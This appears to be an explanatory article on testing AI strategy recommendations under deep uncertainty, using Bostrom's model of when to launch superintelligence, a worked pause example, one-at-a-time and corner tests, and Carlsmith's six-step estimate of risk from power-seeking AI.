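# Testing AI strategy decisions under deep uncertainty: extreme values and the alternatives

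## The question, and a pause decision to test

In robustness testing, analysts check whether a recommendation would still hold if some of its assumptions were wrong. They change the inputs to a calculation, or the calculation itself, and see whether the same option still comes out best. Planners use these tests for long-term decisions about climate and infrastructure. The assumptions behind strategy for advanced AI are especially uncertain, because nobody has yet lived through the events that the calculations describe.

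In a typical case, analysts recommend that a government or an AI company delay the launch of a very capable system by months or years. They report that they tried extreme values for the risk of catastrophe and the pace of safety research, and that the recommendation still held. A minister or a board must then decide whether that is enough to act on. Two teams can both call a result robust after doing very different amounts of work, so much depends on details that summaries tend to omit: which assumptions the analysts varied and how far, whether they varied them one at a time or together, and whether they changed the model's equations.

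### Deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of outcomes. A model here means a set of equations that connects actions to consequences. This definition follows the one used by the DMDU Society, the professional association for decision making under deep uncertainty, and RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines the term with nearly the same three parts.

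A car insurer faces milder uncertainty. It does not know which customers will crash, but it can estimate how many will from years of claims, and nobody disputes that a crash is a loss. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel separate the uncertainties that analysts can treat with probabilities from those they cannot. The second group, which they regard as more important and harder to handle, includes doubt about a model's structure and cases where experts cannot agree on the probabilities. They cite the systems analyst Edward Quade, who wrote in 1989 that stochastic uncertainties were "among the least of our worries".

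AI strategy meets all three parts of the definition. The disagreement over probabilities is the easiest to document. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% to an adapted version of the question among the audience of an event at Harvard. Part of that gap comes from who chose to attend and from changes in the wording. Longtime specialists are no closer to agreement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists published estimates of 50% from Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton and more than 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky.

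The models differ as well. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), reviews several of them in considering when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In Bostrom's summary, the planner in Binder's 2021 model weighs a one-off danger at the moment of transition against background dangers that build up while the world waits. Jones's 2024 model has a constant yearly risk of extinction for as long as a growth-boosting AI runs. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, faster growth can improve long-run survival even if it raises near-term risk, because it shortens a dangerous period. These are different accounts of where the danger lies, and better data on any one input would not settle which to use.

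People also disagree about values, above all about whether a decision about AI should consider only people alive now or also the generations who might follow. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the debates over strategy as polarized. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats deep uncertainty as a constant condition of regulators' work and draws on climate policy, financial regulation and public health for ways to cope with it.

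An analyst can still pick a single probability, say 16%, and calculate from there. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that advice built on such predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. That claim is broad, and plenty of useful policy work rests on forecasts, but a narrower version is hard to dispute. A party that rejects the 16% has no reason to accept what follows from it, and needs to know whether the recommendation would change under its own figure.

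### Parameters and structure, forecasts and choices

A parameter is a number that the analyst feeds into a model, such as the initial risk of catastrophe. The model's structure is its equations, the causes it omits, and the objective it uses to rank the options. The analyst sets a lowest and highest value for each parameter, and these ranges together form the box. Even a thorough test of parameter values inside the box leaves the structure unchanged. For example, if the equations have no term for a rival who keeps building during a pause, changing the parameters will not add one.

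Rewriting a model can shift the boundary between its parameters and its structure. Bostrom's first timing model gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as one next year. His second adds a discount rate, which gives later years less weight. If the initial risk is 50% and safety progress is 1% a year, the best policy without discounting is to launch at once, but with a 3% discount rate it is to wait 29.1 years. Discounting was a matter of structure until the second model made it a parameter, so testing the first model's parameters could not have revealed its effect.

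A stable forecast barely changes when the model's assumptions change, while a stable choice only requires that the same option remain best. Suppose two options are worth 1,200 and 1,195 years of life. The forecasts might be accurate to within 1%, and the ranking could still be wrong. A change in assumptions that raises or lowers both values equally can make the forecasts very inaccurate without changing which option is best. Someone who has to pick an option needs the stable choice, and *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) accordingly presents its method as a way to use computers to make better decisions, without promising better predictions.

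### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The condition is ordinary mortality. Everyone now alive will die, most within decades, but a superintelligence that went well might bring medicine that prevents most of those deaths. He takes the standpoint of people now alive, sets future generations aside, and leaves what he calls the impersonal perspective for later work. From this standpoint, the only loss from extinction is the remaining years of people now alive. Readers have sharply criticized this standpoint, and Bostrom replied that he does not endorse it as the whole truth but that it may be one component of a more plausible view.

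His simplest calculation offers two choices, launching now or never. With 40 years of life left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of universal death is below about 97%. The next model adds time. Safety research lowers the risk while the world waits, but people go on dying in the meantime. In the notation used from here on, the value of a delay of T years is

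V(T) = (1 − e^(−m0·T))/m0 + e^(−m0·T) · (1 − P0·e^(−k·T))/m1

V(T) is the expected number of years a person alive today has left to live, averaged over everyone and over both outcomes of the launch. The model assumes that a launch is possible at any moment, so T can be chosen freely.

The first term counts the years before launch. The yearly death rate m0 is 1/40, or 2.5%, which corresponds to an average of 40 years left to live if the rate stays constant. Bostrom gets the 40 from a world life expectancy at birth of roughly 73 and a median age a little over 30. At this rate, the share of people still alive after T years is e^(−m0·T), which is 97.5% after one year and 81.9% after eight. Adding up that share over the delay gives (1 − e^(−m0·T))/m0, which is 0.99 years of life for a one-year delay and 7.25 for an eight-year one.

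The second term counts the years after launch. It is the product of three factors: again the share of people who live to see the launch, the chance that the launch does not end in catastrophe, and the life expectancy after a success, 1/m1. The risk of catastrophe is P0 if the launch happens today, and safety work shrinks it at the yearly rate k, so after T years it is P0·e^(−k·T). A catastrophe kills everybody at once, leaving zero years after launch. The death rate m1 is 1/1400, about the same as for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, where 0.05% to 0.08% of them die each year.

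Bostrom's tables state safety progress as the percentage of risk removed each year. A percentage g corresponds to a rate of k = −ln(1 − g), so k = 1 means that about 63% of the risk disappears in a year, not all of it.

The formula agrees with the one in Bostrom's Appendix A, where t stands for T and r for k. An independent check exists as well. In the discussion under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who had coded the appendix reported a result for an initial risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year: at the best launch date the remaining risk is 32% and life expectancy is 774 years. To reproduce it, set k = 0.0513 and use the appendix's expression for the best delay,

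T* = (1/k) · ln( P0·(m0 + k)/(m0 − m1) )

This gives 8.8 years, a risk at launch of 31.8% and a V of 773.7. The same commenter found a misprint in Bostrom's table of best delays. For a risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the formula gives 31.4 years. The table has 14.3, which is the figure for the neighbouring 80% case.

That table is a test with extreme values. It covers initial risks from 1% to 99% and yearly progress from zero to 99%, and Bostrom says that some entries are perhaps unrealistically extreme. Most of the best delays are under ten years, and long delays appear only when risk is very high and progress is slow. After trying further variations, he concludes that his robustness checks change the recommendations but don't overturn the basic result. He also writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and in the forum version he advises readers not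 to fixate on the numbers. A decision-maker who reads the conclusion in someone else's summary may not see either caveat.

### Two pauses

The test compares only two options, to keep the arithmetic short. In the short pause, AI is launched after one year, and in the long pause, it is launched after eight. The death rates stay at Bostrom's values, and only the risk and the rate of progress vary.

| Quantity | Meaning | Best estimate | Range |
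|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | risk of catastrophe in a launch today | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| k | yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk | 1 | 0.005 to 2 |
| m0 | yearly death rate before launch | 1/40 | fixed |
| m1 | yearly death rate after a successful launch | 1/1400 | fixed |

The options, best estimates and ranges are illustrative and do not come from any survey or experiment. The range for P0 is narrower than the real dispute, since an analyst who based it on the survey answers above would include both 5% and 50%, and this range excludes both. (The survey question also covers disempowerment and any future AI advance, so its answers are not strictly estimates of P0.) The range for k is much wider. Its ends correspond to removing about 0.5% and 86% of the risk each year.

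At the best estimates, one year of safety work lowers the risk from 20% to 7.4%, and eight years lower it to less than one in ten thousand. That makes the short pause worth about 1,266 life-years per person and the long pause about 1,153. The best delay would be about 2.1 years, worth about 1,298 life-years per person, but the decision-maker in the example can choose only between the short and long pauses.

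Their difference is the quantity to watch. Let D be the advantage of the long pause, V(8) − V(1), so that a positive D favours the long pause and a negative D the short one. Putting the two delays into the formula gives

V(1) = 0.99 + 1365.4·(1 − P0·e^(−k))

V(8) = 7.25 + 1146.2·(1 − P0·e^(−8k))

where 1365.4 and 1146.2 are 1,400 years multiplied by the share of people alive at each launch. Subtracting the first line from the second and collecting the terms without P0 leaves

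D = −212.9 + P0·(1365.4·e^(−k) − 1146.2·e^(−8k))

The constant is the net loss of life-years from waiting seven more years. Between the first year and the eighth, 15.7% of the people now alive die of ordinary causes and each miss a possible 1,400 years, which averages to a loss of 219.2 life-years per person across the whole population. The extra years people live before the later launch offset 6.3 of those. The rest of the formula is the benefit of waiting, which equals the life-years lost to catastrophe with a launch after one year minus those lost with a launch after eight. The rate k appears in both terms with opposite effects, so faster progress can raise or lower D.

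The formula can also be used to test the 1,400-year figure, which Bostrom concedes he picked somewhat arbitrarily. Raising it to 14,000 years increases the value of the short pause from 1,266 to about 12,651 life-years, and that of the long pause from 1,153 to about 11,469. The short pause still has the higher value, even though the original figures would be too low by a factor of about ten as forecasts.

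A reversal is a point where the preferred option changes, so D changes sign. Here that requires the safety gained by waiting to be worth 212.9 life-years per person. At the best estimates, it is worth 100.4.

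## Changing one assumption at a time

The simplest way to look for a reversal is to change one assumption, leave the others at their best estimates, and check which option is best. Kozlova and Yeomans observe in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) that most people outside the specialist field take "sensitivity analysis" to mean only this.

### How the test works

The analyst first runs the model with every parameter at its best estimate and records D, the advantage of the long pause. The analyst then sets one parameter to the bottom of its range and then to the top, recording D each time, and returns it to its best estimate before changing the next. A model with n parameters needs 2n + 1 runs, so the pause model needs five and a model with ten parameters needs 21.

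Analysts often draw the results as a tornado diagram. A vertical line marks the value of D at the best estimates, and a horizontal bar for each parameter shows how far D moved from that line. The longest bar goes on top and the shortest at the bottom, which gives the diagram its tornado shape. When the purpose is a decision, a second vertical line at D = 0 helps, because the decision reverses somewhere along any bar that crosses it. A spider diagram instead has a curve for each parameter, plotting D against the percentage change in that parameter. Kozlova and Yeomans object that this moves every parameter by the same percentages, which rarely suits all of them. In the pause model, a 50% cut takes P0 to the bottom of its range but takes k only to 0.5, although k's range goes down to 0.005.

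The analyst can also work backwards to find the break-even value, at which the two options are equally good. With k at 1, D is −212.9 life-years when P0 is 0 and rises by 501.9 for each unit of P0, so the break-even value of P0 is 212.9/501.9, or about 42%. Bostrom's 97% limit for launching now rather than never is also a break-even value.

The method needs few runs, so it is practical even for a model that takes hours to run. A break-even value also makes disagreements easier to handle. People who put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and at 30% do not have to settle on a number, because both estimates are below the break-even value of 42% and the short pause is the better choice under either. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, argue against the method but acknowledge its appeal. If only one input has changed, any change in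 the output must come from that input. Modellers also trust their baseline and don't like to stray far from it, and a model is less likely to crash when few inputs change. Saltelli and colleagues count that last point against the method, because changing all the inputs at once tends to expose errors in the code.

### Results for the pause decision

The five runs for the pause model give these results:

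| Run | P0 | k | D (life-years per person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 0.2 | 1 | −113 |
| Low initial risk | 0.1 | 1 | −163 |
| High initial risk | 0.4 | 1 | −12 |
| Slow safety progress | 0.2 | 0.005 | −161 |
| Fast safety progress | 0.2 | 2 | −176 |

D is negative in every case, so the short pause is always better. The two options are closest at an initial risk of 40%, where their values differ by about 1%.

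The long pause looks worse at both extremes of k than at the best estimate. If progress is very slow, seven more years of waiting lower the risk only from 19.9% to 19.2%. If progress is very fast, a single year already cuts the risk to 2.7%, so more waiting can't reduce it much further. The extra years help most at some value of k in between, so testing only the extremes misses how strong the case for the long pause can be.

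A full sweep, which moves k through its whole range in small steps, shows that D peaks between the two ends. With P0 at 0.2, its highest value is about −31, when k is about 0.27, a rate at which safety work removes roughly 24% of the remaining risk each year. That is much closer to zero than D is at either end, but it is still negative, so there is no reversal.

The sweep also shows that the tornado diagram understates the effect of k. In a diagram drawn from the five runs, the bar for P0 is 151 life-years long and the bar for k only 63, so the initial risk appears to matter more than twice as much as the rate of progress. Over the full sweep, however, D varies by 145 life-years as k changes, nearly as much as it does for P0. Kozlova and Yeomans warn that tornado diagrams, which use only two points per input, cannot detect nonlinear relationships. Here there is a visible sign of one, because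 the whole bar for k lies on one side of the central line. That can only happen if D both rises and falls as k increases across its range.

The short pause remained the preferred option across the full range of each uncertain assumption, including the extremes, so it is robust by the standard of a one-at-a-time test. But every run kept at least one of the two assumptions at its best estimate, so the test has not ruled out a reversal when both estimates are wrong.

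### A cross inside a sphere

Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to show what the method leaves out. With two parameters, the box of ranges is a square, with P0 along one side, k along the other, and the best estimates at the centre. The one-at-a-time runs all lie on a cross formed by the horizontal and vertical lines through that point. With three parameters, the box is a cube and the cross has three bars, which end at the middle of each face, so no run comes near a corner.

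A sphere that just fits inside the cube passes through all of those tips, so it contains every run. It fills 79% of the cube in two dimensions, 52% in three, 16% in five and about 0.25% in ten, where the exact share is π⁵/(2¹⁰ · 5!). The share falls so fast because each added parameter moves the corners farther from the centre, while the faces stay at the same distance. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the middle of a face is 0.5 from the centre and a corner is 1.58 away.

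Zonta, Jovanovic Buha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model*, a paper on simulating batteries, that even 0.25% overstates the coverage, because the runs lie on the cross, which takes up only a tiny part of the sphere. For the pause model, the confinement of the runs to the cross matters more than the sphere's share of the space. The circle covers 79% of the square, but the test examined only two lines inside it.

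The geometry shows only how much of the box the analyst has not examined. Whether the model's results differ there depends on how the parameters combine.

### When separate effects add up

One-at-a-time results are all an analyst needs if D is a sum of separate effects, one for each parameter. For a single input, the formal condition is that the output equals a function of that input plus a function of all the others (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024, *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*). Changing the input then has the same effect whatever values the others take.

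Suppose that D is −100 at the best estimates in an invented model of this kind. Setting the first parameter to its most favourable value for the long pause adds 60, and doing the same with the second adds 70. D is then −40 in one run and −30 in the other, so the short pause is better in both. Changing both parameters together would raise D to +30, making the long pause better. No single run shows this reversal, but the analyst can find it by adding both changes to the starting value, provided that both extremes could occur in the same future. An analyst who only checks whether D changes sign in each run will miss it, even in a model where the method works perfectly.

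Saltelli and colleagues give a narrower condition, saying the method would be adequate if all models were linear. In a linear model, each assumption has a straight-line effect that doesn't depend on the other assumptions, so the analyst only needs to test the ends of each range. Curved effects can also add up, but then the analyst has to test values across each range to find the highest and lowest results.

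The pause model fails the condition because its formula multiplies the initial risk, P0, by an expression that contains k. Raising P0 by ten percentage points adds about 50 life-years to D when k is 1, but only 26 when k is 0.005 and 18 when k is 2. The changes in the table above therefore cannot be added to find the worst case.

Multiplication of this sort is common. Kozlova and Yeomans give the example of revenue, which is price times quantity. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli use a small model of a disease and two medical tests. Changing the probability that either test is positive on its own barely affects the probability of disease, but raising both together increases it steeply. Anyone could spot this in so small a model by reading the table of probabilities, as they concede, but that would be impossible in a model with dozens of inputs.

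### How common the method is

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed papers published between 2012 and 2017 to find out how often researchers use the method where it does not suffice. They searched the Scopus database for journal articles that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in the title, abstract or keywords, and found about 6,000. They took the twenty most cited from each of 19 subject areas, expecting these to be at least as good as typical work in their field. After removing duplicates across subjects and 44 papers that contained no suitable analysis, they had 280.

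In 57 of the 280 papers (20%), researchers had changed one input at a time in a clearly nonlinear model. For another 125 papers, the reviewers could not tell which method the researchers had used or whether the model was linear. The share is 37% without those papers, or 65% if they count as flawed too, on the view that such a lack of clarity is itself a serious fault.

The 20% figure is the safest of the three, but even it does not quite justify the word "false" in the title. Some of the 57 models may have been nonlinear but additive. The reviewers also judged the methods without rerunning the models, so nobody knows how many conclusions would have changed. Still, these were some of the most cited papers in their fields, and later researchers are likely to copy their methods.

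The more recent review by Kozlova and Yeomans covers real-options analysis, which puts a value on a manager's freedom to postpone, expand or abandon an investment. Most of the studies deal with postponement, which resembles the pause decision. Of 131 articles, 66% changed one input at a time and 22% changed two. Only four varied all the inputs together and measured how much each contributed to the result. Practice across the field is probably worse than these figures suggest, since the sample includes only articles that mention sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords. Zonta and colleagues believe that changing one input at a time is also the most common practice in battery research, although the standard battery model is highly nonlinear.

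Two thirds of the real-options articles tested between two and five inputs, and only 6% tested more than ten. With two to five inputs, the sphere fills between 16% and 79% of the box, so the 0.25% figure for ten inputs overstates the problem for most of these articles. Their larger weakness may be the inputs they did not vary. Bostrom's table of best delays does better than most of the articles in one respect, because it varies the initial risk and the rate of progress together.

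### Choosing the ranges

The result also depends on where the ranges stop. An analyst may take them from published measurements, from the spread of expert opinion, or from a convention such as 25% either side of the best estimate. Measurements do not always give a clear range. Zonta and colleagues found a wide spread in the published parameter values for their battery model, even among cells with identical electrode materials. There are no measurements of the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence, so the analyst has to decide whose opinions to include.

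The next table shows the test on P0 repeated with four ranges. The model, the best estimates and the method stay the same, and k is 1.

| Range for P0 | Possible reason for it | D at the top of the range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0.25 | 25% either side of the best estimate | −87 | robust |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | half and double the best estimate | −12 | robust |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | median survey answer and Hinton's estimate | +38 | reversal |
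| 0.01 to 0.99 | the extremes in Bostrom's table | +284 | reversal |

The range in the running example stops just short of the break-even value of 42%. An analyst could choose that range in good faith, since half and double the best estimate look like reasonable limits. But an analyst could also try several ranges and keep one that gave the desired answer, and a reader of the finished document could not tell which had happened.

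Saltelli and colleagues describe a motive for doing the second. An honest test may produce results ranging from large losses to large gains, which clients seldom want to hear. The economist Edward Leamer suggested that modellers may then "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs until the output looks better. Funtowicz and Ravetz, whom Saltelli and colleagues also cite, use the word pseudo-science for work "where uncertainties in inputs must be suppressed lest outputs become indeterminate". As a safeguard, Saltelli and colleagues point to sensitivity auditing, a review of policy models in which the analyst checks whether anyone has inflated or deflated the input uncertainties.

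Inflating a range is a problem because a very wide range can make almost any recommendation fail. With P0 anywhere from 1% to 99%, neither pause is better at every value, and the decision-maker learns only that the answer depends on the risk. A critic can use a wide range to undermine a recommendation as easily as its author can use a narrow one to support it.

Keeping a parameter fixed amounts to giving it a range of zero width. The pause model does this with life expectancy after a successful launch. A tenfold increase left the short pause ahead, but a decrease can reverse the choice. Bostrom considers a case in which superintelligence does not affect ageing and people live for another 60 years on average, not 1,400. His 97% limit then falls to 33%. In the pause model, with P0 and k still at their best estimates, the same change brings D to +1.2, and the long pause wins. The choice reverses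 when life expectancy falls to about 74 years. At 60 years little is at stake, because the two options are worth 55 and 56 life-years, but the short pause still loses a one-at-a-time test that the original box did not include.

Analysts can guard against some of this by publishing the break-even value beside the range. Here that value is 42% whichever row of the table the analyst picked, and readers can compare it with their own estimate of the risk. It still depends on the analyst's other assumptions, including a k of 1.

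## Testing combinations of extreme values

A corner test covers some of the futures in which several estimates are wrong at once. At each corner of the box, every parameter is at either the lowest or the highest value in its range. The analyst runs the model at every corner and checks whether D changes sign.

### The procedure and its cost

Each parameter has two settings, so a model with n parameters has 2^n corners. The pause model has four corners, a model with six parameters has 64, and a model with twenty has 1,048,576. If one run takes a minute, the twenty-parameter test takes almost two years, while changing one assumption at a time takes 41 minutes.

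Statisticians use the same layout in laboratory experiments and call it a two-level factorial design. The settings can be numbers or categories, and *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* gives two temperatures and two types of catalyst as examples. A corner test can therefore include a yes-or-no assumption, such as whether other countries join a pause, alongside numerical ones.

### When the corners are enough

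The highest and lowest values of D are at corners of the box in some models but not in others. The simplest condition that ensures they are at corners is that D is monotone in each parameter. This means that if the analyst moves one parameter across its range and holds the others fixed, D either never falls or never rises.

1. Start from any point in the box.
2. Move the first parameter to whichever end of its range gives the higher D, and leave the rest alone. Because D never turns round, this move cannot lower it.
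3. Do the same with the second parameter, then the third, and so on to the last.
4. Every parameter is now at an end of its range, so the point is a corner, and D is at least as high there as at the start.

Since the starting point could have been anywhere in the box, no point has a higher D than the highest corner. Moving each parameter to the end with the lower D shows that no point has a lower D than the lowest corner. Untiedt and Lodwick (2007), in *Using Gradual Numbers to Analyze Non-Monotonic Functions of Fuzzy Intervals*, call this the vertex method. The proof still works if the direction of a parameter's effect depends on the other parameters. For example, raising one assumption could increase D when a second assumption is low and decrease it when the second is high.

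A model that is linear in each parameter with the others fixed also qualifies, because a straight line never switches between rising and falling. Such a model can include products of different parameters, so the condition is much weaker than the additivity that one-at-a-time testing needs. *Analysis of parametric biological models with non-linear dynamics* (2012) proves the result in much the same way, one variable at a time. *Time-Constrained Temporal Logic Control of Multi-Affine Systems* (2012) credits Belta and Habets with the stronger result that the model's value at any point inside the box is a weighted average of its values at the corners. At the centre the weights are equal, so the value there is the plain average of all the corner values.

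If D is convex, the corners are guaranteed to include its highest value but not its lowest. A convex function is bowl-shaped, meaning that its graph between any two points lies on or below the straight line joining them. One end of any range is therefore at least as high as everything in between, so the four steps still find the highest value. They can miss the lowest, because the bottom of the bowl may be anywhere in the box. An analyst who recommends the short pause needs to know that D never rises above zero, and if D were convex, four negative corners would prove it. The opposite recommendation would need more than four positive corners, because D could still fall below zero elsewhere in the box.

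### Which corners can be skipped

With 20 parameters, an analyst will want to run only some of the corners, but this can miss exceptions. In *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning*, Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict Californian house prices from eight yes-or-no inputs. A SHAP score measures how much one input contributed to a model's prediction, and it depends on how common each input value is in the population. They gave the frequency of each input a range, which made a box with 256 corners. In one of the cases they examined, closeness to the ocean had a higher score than local income at 252 corners and a lower one at the other four. The difference between two scores is linear in each frequency, so checking every corner is enough to establish whether the ranking depends on the true frequencies, and in this case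 it does. An analyst who had tried 50 corners at random would have missed all four exceptions about 42% of the time.

Cifuentes and colleagues prove that finding the highest possible score is NP-hard even when the model is a simple decision tree, so no known method is fast on every large case.

Knowing more about the model can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If the analyst knows, for every parameter, whether raising it always increases D or always decreases it, two runs are enough, one with every parameter at the end of its range that favours the long pause and one with every parameter at the opposite end. Symmetry can also help. *Bounds on the determinant of an exponential matrix* (2026) concerns a convex function whose variables are interchangeable, on a box where each range begins where the previous one stops. With 20 variables, the maximum must be at one of 21 corners. The assumptions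 in a model of AI risk are rarely interchangeable, so analysts are more likely to benefit from knowing the direction of each parameter's effect.

### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

A well-known calculation of AI risk meets the conditions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. The last two columns below show his estimates moved ten percentage points down and up, with a ceiling of 100%. These adjustments are not his.

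| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 30% | 50% |
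| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

These estimates are out of date. Carlsmith made the report public in April 2021 and warned readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

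The result is the product of the six numbers, so it is linear in each, and the corners give its exact limits. It also rises with every estimate, so only two of the 64 corners are needed, the one with all the low values and the one with all the high values. Changing one estimate at a time by the same ten points moves the result only between 3.9% and 6.4%. A government that had decided to act on any risk above 10% would see a reason to act in the corner test but not in the one-at-a-time results.

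Carlsmith did something similar. He put in low-end and high-end estimates for his premises, and the highest result was about 40%, which requires the six probabilities to average about 86%. He also tried sampling from distributions over the probabilities, which narrowed the range a little, but he noted that this missed some of the correlations.

The limits are exact only if the six estimates can vary independently. The events themselves may be dependent; for example, systems that cause a trillion dollars of damage may also tend to be hard to stop. Conditional probabilities account for this if people estimate them well. Carlsmith warns that they may not, because it is hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so people may treat the steps as less correlated than they are. Errors in the estimates can also be correlated, since someone too optimistic about the third step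 is probably too optimistic about the fourth and fifth. This makes the corner where all six values are high more plausible than it would be if the errors were independent, and corners that mix high and low values less plausible.

Even exact limits apply only to the chain as written and don't show whether its structure is right. Carlsmith notes that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false, and for that reason he would have added a percentage point or two to his 5%.

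### Why intermediate progress favours waiting

The pause model fails the monotone condition because D rises and then falls across the sweep of k. Bostrom observes the same pattern in his best delays, which are longest when safety progress is intermediate to slow. Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch.

The reason is clearest from the decision at a single moment. Suppose that a launch now would carry a risk P, and consider the effect of waiting, as a rate per year for each person alive. People die at the yearly rate m0, and each loses an expected (1 − P)/m1 years of life after the launch. The cost of waiting is therefore m0·(1 − P)/m1. In return, each person gets a year of life before the launch for every year of waiting. Safety work also lowers the risk by k·P a year, which is worth k·P/m1. Waiting stops being worthwhile when cost and benefit are equal:

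m0·(1 − P)/m1 = 1 + k·P/m1

Multiplying by m1 and collecting the terms in P gives the launch threshold,

P* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k)

The best policy is to wait while the risk is above P* and launch once it falls that far. If the initial risk is already below P*, the best policy is to launch at once. Here are the results for an initial risk of 50%:

| k | Risk removed each year | Launch threshold P* | Best delay (years) |
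|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 69% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 32% | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 19% | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.6% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.5% | 0.9 |

Faster progress lowers the threshold, because each year of waiting improves safety more, but it also shortens the time needed to reach any given threshold. The first effect dominates when progress is slow. At k = 0.01 the threshold is 69%, which is above the initial risk, so waiting has no benefit until k reaches about 0.024. With fast progress, the shorter time matters more, and even a threshold of 0.5% takes less than a year to reach. The best delay peaks at about 9.6 years, when k is about 0.08.

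For a 50% risk, Bostrom's table gives a best delay of zero at the slowest rate of progress (k = 0.01) and 11.9 months at the fastest (k = 5). An analyst who tested only these two rates might conclude that a long wait is never justified. But the table also includes intermediate rates, and at 10% progress a year the best delay is 9.4 years.

### A reversal that no corner shows

The same thing happens when choosing between the two pauses. The first four rows of the next table are the complete corner test, and the fifth is a point inside the box.

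| P0 | k | Risk after one year | Risk after eight years | D (life-years per person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 10.0% | 9.6% | −187 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.4% | under 0.01% | −194 |
| 0.4 | 0.005 | 39.8% | 38.4% | −110 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 5.4% | under 0.01% | −139 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 27.3% | 4.7% | +105 |

The short pause is better at all four corners, by wide margins. But at P0 = 0.35 and k = 0.25, the short pause is worth 994 life-years and the long one 1,099. This is the first reversal in the running example, and neither value is extreme. An initial risk of 35% is within the range, and k = 0.25 means that safety work removes 22% of the remaining risk each year. At these values, the long pause's seven extra years cut the risk by 22.5 percentage points, compared with at most 5.4 at any corner.

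One-at-a-time testing also misses the reversal. Changing only P0 to 0.35 gives a D of −37, and changing only k to 0.25 gives −31. Adding both improvements to the starting value of −113 would predict +44, so an analyst who had swept k and added up the effects would at least have suspected a problem. The remaining 61 life-years come from the interaction between the parameters.

Now suppose a colleague finds a k of 0.005 too pessimistic and raises the bottom of the range to 0.2. The short pause now fails, because D is +142 at the corner where P0 is 0.4 and k is 0.2, even though a smaller box should make the test easier to pass. The wider range had made the test weaker because its lower test point was well past the peak of D, where D is much lower, while 0.2 is near the peak. If D were monotone in every parameter, this could not happen, because the corners would show the true limits and widening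 a range could only push those limits apart. When the model has a hump, an analyst who widens a range out of caution may hide the result the test was meant to find, and readers will probably take the wide range as a sign of rigour.

The corner test correctly finds the lowest D in the box, −194, but misses the highest, +151, which occurs at P0 = 0.4 and k = 0.27. Sampling is needed to estimate how much of the box favours the long pause.

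### Checking for humps, thresholds and feedback

An analyst who has the equations can check the condition directly. *Non-linear extension of interval arithmetic and exact resolution of interval equations* (2020) uses partial derivatives, which give the rate at which a result changes as one parameter moves and the others stay fixed. If none of them is zero anywhere in the box, the highest and lowest values are at corners. In the pause model, the derivative of D with respect to P0 is

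1365.4·e^(−k) − 1146.2·e^(−8k)

which is positive for every k in the range, so a higher initial risk always favours the long pause. The derivative with respect to k is

P0·(9169.8·e^(−8k) − 1365.4·e^(−k))

which is positive for small k, reaches zero at about 0.27, and is negative after that. This identifies k as the problem and also shows how to repair the test. The analyst can keep P0 at its two ends and sweep k through its whole range. To find the highest D, the sweep is needed only at P0 = 0.4, and it leads straight to the +151.

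Software can look for changes of direction in larger models by calculating limits for each derivative over the whole box, as in *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020). If both limits have the same sign, the output moves in only one direction as that parameter changes. If they have different signs, the output may change direction, or the limits may be too loose. Untiedt and Lodwick give the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. Simple interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x as unrelated and gives limits of −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. The derivative for P0 has the same problem. Taking its two terms separately gives limits of about −917 and +1,359. Rewriting it as e^(−k)·(1365.4 − 1146.2·e^(−7k)) shows that it is always positive, because the bracket is at least 258 throughout the range.

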